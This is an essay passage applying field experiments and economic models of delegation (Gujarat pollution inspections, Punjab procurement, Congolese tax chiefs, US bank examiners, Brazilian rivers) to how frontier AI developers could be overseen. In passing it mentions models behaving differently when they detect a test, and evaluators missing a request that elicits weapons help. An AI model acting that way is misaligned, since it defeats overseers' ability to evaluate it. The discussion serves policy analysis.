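So far, local actors have had information that the centre could get only by asking for it, checking it or gathering it again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI could weaken this advantage. They model a headquarters and several local managers, as in a chain of cafés. Each café needs a physical asset, such as the premises and ovens, and an information asset, the manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood.

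Brynjolfsson and Hitzig formalize Hayek's argument with a model in which contracts cannot cover everything, so the parties bargain over the proceeds later. People put in more effort if they own assets that would still earn them something if the bargaining failed. If only the manager can have the local knowledge, she should also own the café, because ownership gives her more reason to learn what her customers want and doesn't change headquarters' incentives.

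They think AI can make such knowledge transferable in several ways. It can put old records into a form that people elsewhere can search, learn skills from recordings of experts at work, and find patterns that no person had noticed. Once the knowledge can move, headquarters can own it along with the café and coordinate all the branches. A further obstacle is that headquarters can process only so much information, and AI raises that limit as well. With identical managers, central ownership is better if

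λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of local managers, each with one bundle of assets, and K is the number of those bundles that headquarters can process. The gain from coordination, λ, is the factor by which the return to extra effort rises when headquarters directs several assets together. Local autonomy, α, is the return to her effort that a manager could obtain on her own, as a share of what she and headquarters could obtain together using only her asset.

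With ten managers and an α of 0.2, if headquarters can process five of the ten bundles, λ, the factor by which coordination multiplies returns, must exceed about 2.49 for the condition to hold. If headquarters can process all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24, so doubling its capacity halves the required multiplier. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may still be better even where the condition fails. The condition also assumes that λ stays the same however many assets headquarters combines, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit is a strong assumption.

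The evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. These examples show that decisions can move to the centre once sales data are available there. They are weak evidence about transformative AI, since they mostly predate it and retail chains grew for many other reasons.

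Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss forces that work against centralisation. Some knowledge is hard to codify, particularly physical skills, the reading of facial expressions, and rare cases with little data. In radiology, their example, errors are most dangerous in the rare cases. Even an economy run entirely by AI would leave some decisions to local systems, because signals take time to travel and no contract can cover every contingency. Laws may require a human decision-maker or prevent companies from pooling data, and people may prefer a human judge or therapist. Local decisions can also be better in periods of turbulence and innovation, which fairly describes frontier AI at present.

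They expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. In slides with the same title, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) consider the objection that AI might help the periphery as much as the centre. They reply "maybe" and point to early evidence that single AI agents do better than complicated teams of agents. (The slides list Hitzig's affiliations as Harvard and OpenAI.) The objection seems stronger than they allow, because a hospital regulator with a capable model could learn much about a developer's system that it previously had to take on trust.

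Their model is about who should own productive assets, not about public oversight. A headquarters that owns the cafés keeps part of what they earn, which gives it a reason to use the local knowledge well. A regulator owns neither the developer nor its profits, so the numerical condition cannot show whether a country should have a central AI authority. The point about capacity still applies, since an overseer with good AI tools could search far more logs and incident reports than its staff could read.

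But a chain that owns its stores also owns the tills, which record every sale whether or not the local manager wants headquarters to see it. An AI regulator depends on records that the developer designs, keeps and hands over. More processing power would help the regulator find what is in those records, but it couldn't supply the results of a test that the developer chose not to run.

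## Field and laboratory experiments on local discretion

The formal models weigh how much a local actor knows against how far its aims differ from the overseer's, but they take both as given. Economists have measured something close to each in six experiments, five in the field (in India, Pakistan, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and one in a laboratory. None involved AI. The field experiments assigned factories, officials, neighbourhoods or villages to different arrangements by lottery, so later differences between the groups reflect the arrangement rather than the kind of place that would have chosen it.

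### Officials who choose for themselves

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates factories in a heavily industrial state in western India. Its inspectors sample air and waste water, and the board can send a warning, cut off a plant's electricity or order it to close. In one case from its files, inspectors visited a plant in September 2008, and the following January the board ordered it to close. The plant installed new equipment sixteen days later and received a second closure order in May. It changed its production process and got permission in June to operate again.

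*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the board that began in August 2009 and covered 960 plants. The inspection rate roughly doubled at 480 plants and continued as before at the other 480. A lottery determined which plants got the extra inspections, so officials could not send them to the plants they most suspected. According to the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), plants in both groups had received about 1.2 inspections each in the previous year, and around two-fifths had received fewer than the rules prescribed. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a report came from.

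The extra inspections achieved little. When surveyors working for the researchers measured pollution at the end, about 61% of readings at ordinary plants were within the legal limit. Extra inspections raised that share by 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1, so the true effect could be close to zero. They had no detectable effect on the share of readings below two, five or ten times the limit, which suggests that the plants that responded had been only just over the line. A letter reminding plants of their obligations did nothing measurable either. (About 18% of plants dropped out before the final survey, mostly because they had closed, but the rates were similar in the two groups.)

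This seems to be because the board already knew where the worst plants were. The random visits found many more plants slightly over the limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit, and the board penalised only the worst. According to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, an average plant would have escaped a penalty even if inspectors had come every day.

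The experiment gave the treated plants more inspections and assigned them without regard to what officials knew. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues modelled how the board picks its targets and how plants respond, and fitted the model to the experimental data. They found that half of the plants receive less than one inspection a year, while the plants that officials expect to be dirtiest may receive ten. In their simulation, an inspection assigned by the board reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. This is the study's main figure in favour of discretion, but it depends on the model as well as on the experimental data.

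More direct, though statistically weaker, evidence comes from the plants without extra inspections. The surveyors never gave their final readings to the board, yet plants with higher readings received more inspections over the following year. Duflo and colleagues sorted the plants into bands of pollution and found that each step up was associated with about 0.17 more inspections, compared with an average of 1.4 per plant, though this result is significant only at the 10% level. Plants at more than five times the limit received about 0.67 more inspections than plants within it. The pattern did not weaken after the researchers controlled for each plant's size, fuel and industry and for the board's own latest readings. Apart from the plant's description and their own measurements, officials were apparently using the kind of local knowledge Hayek described, such as complaints from neighbours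 or a manager's reputation.

The officials still had little information. They judged a plant's pollution for the year from a couple of visits of about half an hour each, and they missed most of what it emitted. Simulations in the supplement suggest that a regulator that can see only a small part of the variation between plants should concentrate its visits on the few that look worst. With better information, it should spread its visits more widely, to catch plants that could clean up cheaply.

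Random selection is also a weak benchmark. Nobody would propose overseeing AI developers that way, and a formula based on each plant's fuel, size and record would presumably have done better than the random schedule. The people exercising discretion in Gujarat also worked for the regulator and had no stake in a factory's profits unless it bribed them, a possibility the model includes. The study therefore supports letting an AI overseer's own testers decide what to investigate, but it provides no evidence on whether developers should decide for themselves.

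Procurement officers are a harder case, because they can profit from their own decisions. In Punjab, Pakistan, they buy supplies for public offices, and a monitor must approve their purchases under the rules. An officer who knows the local suppliers may find a better deal than he would by following a rule, but he may also favour a friend or take a cut. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, tested two responses to this problem, giving officers more autonomy from the monitor and paying them for good performance.

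Autonomy alone lowered the prices that officers paid by 9%, without lowering the quality of what they bought. Officers with more autonomy spent more time on procurement, but this lowered prices only if their monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Performance pay had little effect overall, but it worked for officers whose monitors approved purchases promptly.

These results make sense if officers face different obstacles to getting a good price. Under a slow monitor, the obstacle is delay. A bonus does not help, because the officer cannot speed up approval, and a supplier who expects to wait months for payment will probably charge more for the wait. Under a prompt monitor, the officer already has enough control over the purchase but may lack a reason to bargain.

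Bandiera and colleagues model monitors as a second set of agents with private aims, whereas the formal models of delegation mostly assume that the overseer wants what is best for the public. In their model, the best allocation of authority depends on whether the officer's or the monitor's aims are closer to the organisation's goals. An AI licensing body could fail in the same way as a slow monitor if its staff take the blame for a bad release but not for holding back a useful one. The evidence about monitors is weaker than the evidence for the 9%, because the lottery assigned autonomy and pay but not monitors, and offices with slow monitors may differ from the rest in other ways.

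VoxDev's *Autonomy* recommends giving officials more freedom and rigorously auditing their purchases afterwards. That suits stationery, because an auditor who later finds an inflated invoice can still punish the officer, and the state has lost only a little money. For AI, this approach has the same limit as contingent delegation, because a later audit cannot undo the release of model weights.

### Asking local people without handing over authority

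In Gujarat and Punjab, the people who had the knowledge also made the decisions. Hayek allowed for another arrangement, in which local people cooperate with whoever decides. An experiment in the Congolese city of Kananga tested almost exactly this arrangement.

In 2018, Kananga's government could send either its own agents or the city chiefs to collect a property tax. Bergeron, Kabue Ngindu and Tourek describe the chiefs as informal leaders, selected by local notables, who settle disputes, provide local public goods and help decide who benefits from development programmes. In *Local Elites as State Capacity*, Balán, Bergeron and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of collector by randomly assigning each neighbourhood to one or the other. The neighbourhoods contained 45,162 properties, according to their working paper.

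Where chiefs collected the tax instead of state agents, the share of owners who paid was 3.2 percentage points higher and revenue was 44% higher. If the average payment was the same under both kinds of collector, these figures imply that few owners paid either one, about 7% for the state's agents and a little over 10% for the chiefs. The chiefs also took more bribes, though Balán and colleagues found no damage to people's trust in government or their willingness to pay tax in principle. This is close to the trade-off in Dessein's model, where a principal who delegates gains information but loses control.

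Chiefs could have done better for two reasons. They might know which households were able and willing to pay, and spend their time on those. Or they might be more persuasive, since it is awkward to refuse a man who may later settle your quarrel with a neighbour. Only the first is an advantage in information, and chiefs can share it by telling state collectors which households to visit, though they can't transfer their standing.

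Balán and colleagues therefore included another group of neighbourhoods, in which state agents consulted the chief before going out to collect, so that the state used the chief's knowledge but kept its authority. They conclude from the results that the chiefs' advantage came from directing visits to households that were likely to pay. At the door, chiefs were not notably better than state agents at getting the money.

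This counts against the strong form of the knowledge argument, in which local information is useful only to the person who has it. A chief could apparently pass on much of what he knew about his neighbours in a conversation. An overseer should therefore ask local people for what they know before delegating to them, particularly if they are inclined to take bribes.

How far the lesson extends to AI depends on who supplies the information. A chief had no obvious reason to lie about which of his neighbours could pay, apart from protecting a few friends, so his bias was probably small. In the cheap-talk model, asking works when bias is small. A clinic that reports how its staff use a model is in a similar position, unlike a developer that reports whether its own model is safe to release. A single tax campaign also could not show what happens when the government asks repeatedly. Households that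 come to see the chief as an informer may tell him less, and he may then have less to pass on.

The chiefs' information was also easy to evaluate, because a household either paid or it didn't. Often the local and central parties disagree about what counts as a good decision, so a comparison between them depends on who chooses the criteria.

Indonesia's programmes for the poor are a good example. A government that wants to help the poorest households would ideally look at their incomes. But, as Alatas and colleagues explain, most potential recipients in developing countries work in the informal sector and have no verifiable records of earnings. One solution is a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's consumption from the assets it owns and so relies entirely on hard information. Another is to ask neighbours which households are poorest.

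*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) tested both methods in 640 villages. Some villages used the formula, some had villagers rank every household from richest to poorest, and others used a hybrid of the two. The study counted a household as poor if it consumed less than two dollars per person a day, adjusted for local prices. By that measure, the formula identified the poor somewhat better than the villagers or the hybrid did, but the difference was too small to change poverty much under a typical programme.

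The data did not support the idea that village elites had steered the benefits to their friends and relatives. Communities seem instead to have used a different idea of poverty. Alatas and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that the communities' lists matched villagers' rankings of one another, and households' ratings of themselves, better than they matched spending per head. Villagers were also more satisfied with the lists made at the meetings.

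The formula did better on the measure it was built to predict, while the meetings did better on the villagers' own measure. It would be easy to make the mistake of judging AI oversight by only one such measure. Suppose a national authority and a hospital regulator each write rules for a model that sorts patients' messages, and an evaluator compares them by how often an urgent message waits more than an hour. The national authority may well do better if it designed its rules around that figure. Patients might care at least as much about whether they can still reach a nurse, which the comparison would not measure. Readers of such a comparison need to know who chose the measure, and why, before they conclude that either body has better information.

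This kind of disagreement is less of a problem for limits on severe risks, because almost everyone agrees that mass deaths are bad. People still differ over how much risk to accept.

The Indonesian result also limits how far the Gujarat result supports discretion. The board's officials in Gujarat did better than a lottery, but the Indonesian villagers did no better than a formula at the task the formula was designed for, though they surely knew a great deal about their neighbours. Local judgment may add little when an overseer has agreed on what it wants to predict and can observe reasonable proxies for it.

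### Auditors whom the factory pays

Some of the plants in the Gujarat inspection experiment also had to submit reports by private auditors. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who found too much pollution could expect to lose the customer.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement. Of the 473 eligible plants, 233 joined the new scheme and 240 kept the old one. Under the new scheme, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditors, and a separate team went back to some plants to repeat the measurements (a back-check). In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on the accuracy of the reports.

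Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal standard, although the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that broke the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution, even though the standard had not changed.

The auditors improved once honest reporting no longer lost them business, though they used the same instruments as before and visited the same kinds of plants. They could have told the board about the pollution all along, but they had been sending it false readings. Although pollution readings are hard information, hardly anyone checked them under the old system, so auditors could report false ones as easily as true ones.

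The auditors misreported because their income depended on the party they were reporting on. This is the strongest evidence in the six experiments against relying on local actors, but it concerns only that financial relationship. The inspectors in Gujarat and the chiefs in Kananga used their knowledge reasonably well, though neither group behaved perfectly. Whether an AI evaluator is private or public probably matters less than whether the developer can replace it with a more agreeable one.

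The scheme introduced its changes together, so the experiment's results don't show how much each one contributed. Paying auditors centrally without back-checks might have made them lazy instead of dishonest, and back-checks might have been enough even if plants had kept paying. The results are therefore a weaker guide for anyone who wants to adopt only part of the scheme. The International Growth Centre's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* records that the board later issued new guidelines based on the findings.

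The supplement to Duflo and colleagues' inspection study gives some evidence about which plants improved. Among plants without extra inspections, the audit scheme had no clear effect on the share of readings within the legal limit. It raised the share below ten times the limit by about 1.7 percentage points, from about 97.5%, which would mean that most of the extreme readings disappeared. Extra random inspections had no such effect. This contrast may not hold up, because the audit scheme's effect is significant only at the 10% level and the scheme had no significant effect at the other three thresholds.

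### Keeping authority when it costs money

Even if an overseer clearly should delegate, it might not. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) studied this in *The Lure of Authority*, using a laboratory game that closely follows Aghion and Tirole's model. One player starts with the right to choose between projects and can hand that right to a subordinate. Both can spend effort on finding out which project is best.

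Players often kept the right to decide when they would have earned more by giving it away, and they seemed to value authority for its own sake. Those who held it put in more effort than was worthwhile for them, while a large percentage of subordinates put in less than was worthwhile. Fehr (2010), lecturing on an early version of the work, reported that a substantial minority of subordinates made no effort at all, even though they could have gained money by trying. He also reported that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than equal gains, predicted who would keep authority.

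The laboratory subjects seem to have been discouraged by more than the lower chance of a reward. Aghion and Tirole's model includes only that effect, so it may understate the harm of central control. In the earlier example, keeping control was worth 0.68 to the overseer and delegating was worth 0.74. If a quarter of the developer's staff gave up under central control, the 0.68 would fall to about 0.64, though the overseer's own excess effort would offset some of that drop.

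The experiment also gives a reason not to let an overseer decide case by case how much to delegate. A body that starts with the power to approve every release may keep it long after learning that most releases are harmless. If a legislature wants clinics or sector regulators to make certain decisions, it would be safer to assign those decisions in the law. Company executives are presumably also attached to their authority, and may resist outside control even where it would benefit their firm. But laboratory subjects play for modest sums and answer to nobody, whereas a regulator answers to ministers, courts and the press. That accountability might make a regulator more willing to delegate, or less willing if officials fear blame for whatever a delegate does.

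### From 960 factories to a handful of developers

The field experiments worked because there were many factories, neighbourhoods and villages, and what happened in one had little effect on the rest. Frontier developers are few, and they watch one another closely. Suppose a lottery puts three of six developers under a new system of oversight. There are 20 ways to choose three from six, so even if all three did better than each of the others, the chance of that happening by luck would be one in 20. The most favourable result possible would barely reach the usual standard of significance.

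A similar trial with six firms would also be imprecise. The Gujarat survey covered 791 plants and measured the effect on compliance with a standard error of 2.1 points. If the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of firms, it would be about 24 points with six. That is too large to detect the modest improvements that regulation usually brings, though the trial could detect very large ones.

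Rare and extreme harms are a worse problem than small numbers. Each of the field experiments measured a frequent outcome, such as a price or a tax payment. In a hypothetical version of the Punjab experiment, autonomy saves 9 rupees on every purchase but also creates a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing 100,000 rupees. The expected loss is 20 rupees per purchase, so autonomy does more harm than good. Yet there is an 82% chance that no such loss occurs in a trial of 1,000 purchases, in which case the measured effect would be a saving of 9 rupees per purchase. A trial of lighter oversight for frontier models could mislead in the same way, recording faster releases and satisfied customers but missing the rare harm that matters most.

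For that reason, the experiments apply best to rules for particular uses. Thousands of clinics, schools and banks use these models, and their failures are frequent enough to count. A health authority could let half of its clinics choose their own settings, give the other half a common rule, and compare the results within a year. It could also add a group like the third one in Kananga, for which a central body would write the rule after talking to the clinics' nurses.

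An overseer with six AI developers to inspect can visit them all, but it has to choose which models, training runs and records to examine inside each one. The Gujarat findings on targeting probably matter most for that choice. If one log in 10,000 shows dangerous behaviour, a random sample of 1,000 logs has about a one-in-ten chance of including any. Someone who knows where to look could do far better, but a new AI authority would lack the years of visits that Gujarat's officials had to draw on.

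Some random checks would still be worthwhile, because inspectors who choose where to look find only what somebody already suspects. Only a survey of all the plants, clean and dirty, showed how much the board was missing. An overseer could similarly test its judgment by examining a small random sample of logs alongside the ones its staff had picked.

The Gujarat auditing reforms would be somewhat less effective for frontier AI. Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because no plant could tell which auditor it would get. If only three or four evaluators can test a frontier model, a developer can guess that each will be back soon, and an evaluator that hopes for other work from the developer still has a reason to be lenient. Paying evaluators centrally does not depend on having many of them, so it should transfer better.

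Back-checks require a right answer to check against. In Gujarat, a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and see whether the auditor's figure was about right. A second team of AI evaluators can likewise rerun a test and catch an evaluator who invented the result. But if neither team has thought of the request that gets a model to help with a weapon, their reports will agree and both will pass as accurate.

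## Studies of working regulators and planning systems

Governments don't assign bank supervisors at random, but regulatory authority does shift. Agencies close offices, laws require different examiners to take turns at the same firm, reforms reach some cities before others, and legislatures redraw borders. When such a change is unrelated to the outcome being studied, researchers can treat it like random assignment. These studies can follow regulators for decades, long enough to see banks fail. However, researchers must argue that the change was unrelated to the outcome, which random assignment would have guaranteed.

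### Comparisons without a lottery

Suppose a bank supervisor closes one of its local offices. Over the next two years, capital at the banks that office supervised falls from 10% of assets to 9.4%. At neighbouring banks under a different office, it falls from 10% to 9.8%. The neighbours show roughly what would have happened without the closure, so the closure's estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, 0.4 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It gives the right answer only if capital ratios in the two groups would have moved together without the closure, which nobody can observe. Researchers therefore check whether the ratios moved together beforehand, and run placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none.

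Other designs remove other sources of error. If two examiners take turns at the same bank, differences between banks can't explain why their ratings differ. If a reform reaches hundreds of cities on different dates, a single recession or cold winter can't explain the results. However, cities that reformed early are a poor comparison for later ones if the reform's effects are still growing. When a border moves, researchers can compare the same place before and after the change.

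In all of these designs, the change may be a response to trouble instead of its cause. An agency might close an office because the local banks are in decline. A district might leave its county because it is growing fast, and growth pollutes rivers regardless of who governs the district.

### When the examiners move away

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's nationally chartered banks from a headquarters in Washington and more than 60 field offices. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) studied what banks did after their supervising office closed. They identified the closures from the agency's old internal telephone directories, which list the offices' addresses for each year from 1984 to 2014.

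Banks that lost their local supervisory office paid more cash to shareholders, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017), a summary by the same three economists, reports that their ratio of core capital to assets fell by an additional 3.7%. This is a percentage of the ratio itself, so a ratio of 10% would drop to about 9.6%. Dividends rose by 10% more than at unaffected banks, and failures became more common two to three years after the closure.

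The OCC usually closed a small office when a larger one nearby was losing business, and merged the two, so trouble at the small office's banks doesn't seem to have prompted the closure. In slides from 2017, Gopalan and colleagues show that capital at the two groups of banks moved in parallel before the closure. The gap opened about a year afterward and lasted more than four years. State-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC does not supervise, showed no effect. Where the agency opened an office, nearby banks cut their borrowing by a similar amount.

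The evidence on bank failures is weaker. In the slides, a closure raised a bank's chance of failing in any one quarter by 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points. The lower estimate comes from the stricter comparison and is significant only at the 10% level. Loan losses did not clearly rise.

What makes the result surprising is that Washington could see every bank's capital ratio throughout, because banks report it regularly. The ratio is hard information, and distance did nothing to it. It does not fully show how risky a bank's loans are, however, and an examiner who visits often can form a view of that and demand more capital than the legal minimum. Gopalan and colleagues trace the effect to the ratings that examiners give banks. They also find that it stayed about the same throughout the period, even though office technology went from typewriters to email. This is awkward for anyone who expects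 better data systems to make local staff unnecessary. (The claim that the lost information is a matter of distance has some support, since the effect was larger where the closure added more driving time. But in the 2017 tables that link is clear for only one size group of banks.)

Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2024), in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, reached similar conclusions about small community banks under three federal regulators between 2002 and 2013. They compared banks whose supervising regulatory office had closed with banks in the same county that answered to a different office. Affected banks increased their lending by 6–10%, mostly in riskier categories such as commercial property. They also set aside less money for bad loans and did so later. Banks whose supervising office had closed before the 2008–09 financial crisis were more likely to fail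 during it.

The affected banks also earned lower returns for the risk they took, which Lim and colleagues take as a sign that examiners had been giving useful advice. An examiner who has seen many banks can supply some of the outside information that Hayek's man on the spot lacks. An evaluator who has tested models from several developers could do the same for each developer.

Some of this knowledge disappears if the people who have it leave. Lim and colleagues cite Kandrac and Schlusche's study of a regional savings bank regulator that moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of its examiners quit, and the banks they had supervised became riskier.

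The offices in these studies all belonged to a central agency, either the OCC or another federal regulator, which kept the legal power to act on what its examiners found. Carletti and her co-authors had warned that local supervisors with aims of their own may gather less information for a central agency. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that, at the OCC, the gains from being close to the banks outweighed any such loss. Their study is therefore good evidence for placing a central overseer's staff near the companies they watch, but it offers little evidence about giving authority to someone else.

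### Fixed quotas and distant factories

A central body can also lose information by committing to a rule that cannot take it into account. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in rural China in the famine of 1959–61. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that the countryside as a whole kept enough food to prevent a severe famine if it had been evenly distributed. Death rates varied widely between regions and were higher, only in those years, in regions that produced more food per person.

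Their explanation is how the state collected grain. It based each region's quota on the expected harvest, took a larger share from more productive regions, and could not adjust the quotas to the actual harvest.

A small example shows how this could starve the regions that grew the most. Two regions have the same population, and each person needs 80 units of grain to survive. The state expects a harvest of 110 units per person in region A and 200 in region B, and sets quotas of 5 and 95 to leave 105 in each. Both harvests are then 15% smaller than expected. Region A grows 93.5 and keeps 88.5. Region B grows 170, hands over 95 and keeps 75, which is less than the 80 each person needs. Yet the two regions have 81.75 units per person left on average, so a state that knew the actual harvests could have collected the same amount of grain without starving anyone.

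A villager could see how much grain was in the barn, and a clerk could have written it down, so the missing fact was neither soft nor tacit. But quotas that respond to reports give every village a reason to report a bad harvest, just as Hurwicz's factory manager had a reason to hide spare capacity. During the Great Leap Forward, many local officials instead exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. A flexible quota would therefore have needed somebody to check the barns.

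The famine had several causes, and no part of China kept flexible quotas for comparison. Meng and colleagues infer the role of procurement from an odd pattern of deaths that few explanations besides an inflexible system can account for. Their argument is persuasive about where people died, but somewhat less so about how many would have lived under another system. The lesson for AI applies to limits that an overseer sets in advance from a forecast. If models improve in unexpected ways, a fixed limit will be most wrong where the forecast was worst, and developers will often see the error before the overseer does.

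Later Chinese governments seem to have taken distance into account. *Hayek, Local Information, and Commanding Heights* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2017) examines which state-owned firms higher levels of government transferred to lower ones. It uses an annual survey of industrial firms, which the team followed from 1998, according to VoxChina's *Hayek, Local Information, and the Decentralization of Chinese State-owned Enterprises*. The farther a firm was from the government that oversaw it, the more likely that government was to transfer it to a lower level. In a working-paper version, Huang and colleagues reason that governments know more about nearby firms.

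Distance mattered more where communication was difficult and where firms' performance varied more. A ministry can judge a distant steelworks by the others only if they all perform alike; otherwise it needs information about each one.

The pattern was much weaker among firms in strategic industries that the central government oversaw. The government apparently kept control of these firms at almost any distance, presumably because it thought losing control would be worse than losing information. Huang and colleagues found little support for the alternative explanation that conflicts of interest between governments and managers caused the overall pattern. But their study shows where officials chose to delegate, not whether the firms did better afterwards. It is evidence that people who run planning systems believe Hayek's argument, but they could be mistaken.

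### Two examiners at one bank

State-chartered banks in the United States have both a state and a federal supervisor. For many of them, the law requires state and federal examiners to take turns inspecting the bank. Both apply the same rules and give the same kind of rating. The bank can't choose which one comes next, so the rotation is a good test of whether local and central officials judge alike.

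*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) reports that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then reversed part of this by raising ratings more often. The same banks also reported worse loans under federal examiners, which suggests that they had been describing their loans too favourably to state examiners.

The banks' later records suggest that the federal examiners' tougher ratings were more accurate. In the 2013 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues found that a bank whose state examiners had been more lenient than its federal ones was more likely to end up in severe distress. This counts against the possibility that federal examiners marked banks down because they knew too little about a town to recognize a safe loan. In the 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues also found more failures in states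 with more lenient examiners, but this comparison is less convincing than the one between individual banks because a weak local economy could produce both leniency and failures.

The gap between the examiners is better established than its cause, because the versions differ on why state examiners were lenient. The 2012 draft attributes some of the variation between states to capture, the industry's undue influence over its regulator, and some to the characteristics of supervisory staff. The 2013 version finds no support for corruption as an explanation, including the hope of a later job in banking. It points to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money.

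The remedy for lenient state bank examiners depends on why they are lenient. A larger budget could help if they lack trained staff, but it would not remove a concern for the local economy, which is a bias in the sense of the formal models. When a state examiner spares a bank, local borrowers keep their credit, while a national insurance fund pays most of the cost if the bank fails. State officials would face similar incentives if they oversaw an AI developer that employed thousands of their residents.

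Letting banks choose their regulator may weaken supervision. Lim and colleagues cite Rezende, who found that banks got better ratings after they switched regulators but also failed more often.

### Replacing local reports with instruments

For years, China's central government depended on local officials to report their cities' air quality, although a bad figure could count against the official who sent it. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) describes how the government introduced automatic monitoring from 2014. Cities changed over on different days.

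In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings from just before and just after each changeover, making 654 comparisons in all. There was no reason to expect the air itself to change that day, but reported concentrations of PM10 (airborne particles up to ten micrometres across) rose at once by 35% and stayed higher. If the new readings are right, a city with a true level of 100 had been reporting about 74.

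In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, where officials probably had more to hide. A new instrument that reads higher than the old one could also cause a jump on a single day, but that alone would not explain this pattern. The false figures had misled residents as well as the central government. Once the automatic readings appeared, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, and such searches predict purchases well.

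In this case the centre gained information by removing local officials from the reporting chain. This approach suits facts like dust concentration, where everyone agrees on what to measure and a sensor can measure it automatically. Measuring dust did not require the officials' soft information, and their discretion over the readings had caused the error. Officials still knew which factory was responsible and what the problem would cost to fix, which a sensor cannot record.

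Software or hardware could automatically record some of what an overseer of frontier AI wants to know, such as how much computing power a company used, which version of a model was running, and how often a filter blocked a request. The overseer would still need assurance that the developer cannot alter the record. No instrument can yet measure whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, so an overseer still needs people to design the tests and argue about the results.

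### Rivers that leave the county

A well-informed and honest local government may still make decisions that are bad for everyone downstream. Brazil's counties (*municípios*) control zoning, can fine polluters, and decide whether people may build homes without sewers beside a river. Brazil often splits its counties, and their number rose from 4,492 in 1991 to 5,807 in 2005. Each split makes some of a county's residents the responsibility of another county government.

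Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, combined the changing borders with 5,989 measurements of river water taken at 372 pairs of monitoring stations from 1990 to 2007. They measured pollution by biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen used over five days as the organic matter in a litre of water breaks down. The stations stayed in place while the borders moved, so differences between stretches of river could not explain the results.

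Pollution rose by about 2.1% for every kilometre closer a station was to the point where the river left the county. It rose faster near the border, then tended to level off or fall on the other side, where new pollution at the top of the next county's stretch would harm that county's own residents. Each additional border between two stations added about 3%. A typical new border raised pollution at a nearby station by around 9% in total, from 3.5 milligrams per litre to just under the limit of 4 for recreational use.

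Districts that break away may be growing faster than others, so Lipscomb and Mobarak ran several checks. When they pretended that the splits had happened earlier than they did, the distance pattern disappeared. In the same test, the estimate for extra border crossings became statistically insignificant but was still about 60% as large as the real one, so the 3% figure is less reliable than the distance pattern. When they compared only places that split, by how far the border moved, the figure rose to around 5%. Pollutants from soil erosion, which a county cannot easily steer towards its border, showed no such pattern. Satellite images suggest how counties steered other pollution there, since night-time lights along the river grew more in areas that had become the downstream end of a county, though the difference was tiny.

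Dahis and Szerman (2021), in *Development via Administrative Redistricting*, studied the same kind of reform by comparing Brazilian municipalities whose requests to split were approved with others whose requests failed because the government had tightened the rules. Public services improved in the new municipalities, which were closer to their residents and could adapt policy to what those residents wanted. Both halves of Oates's argument therefore appear in Brazil, where smaller governments served their own residents better but sent more sewage to their neighbours.

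Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, found that water quality was 4% worse downstream of states that had taken over enforcement of the Clean Water Act. This complicates Oates's report that environmental quality did not worsen when American states took on more responsibility in the 1980s, because a study that measured only conditions inside each state could easily miss harm downstream. Merging jurisdictions seems to have the opposite effect. EPIC's *The Environmental and Economic Consequences of Internalizing Border Spillovers*, a seminar summary, describes more than 3,000 mergers of Chinese townships between 2002 and 2008. Polluting firms that had been on a township's edge received smaller subsidies and paid more tax after a merger put them in the middle of a larger township.

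Brazil has tried a remedy that leaves the counties in charge. Officials from all levels of government, water users and civic groups exchange information and bargain in river-basin committees. Pollution rose by 2.1% per kilometre towards the border where no committee operated, compared with 0.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero, where one did. However, only 339 of the measurements come from places with a committee, and Lipscomb and Mobarak call this result merely suggestive.

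Even if every county had reported perfectly, each mayor would still have had the same reason to put the settlement at the downstream end, so the river could still have got worse. Similarly, a state regulator might know exactly what a developer is doing and approve it anyway, because most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

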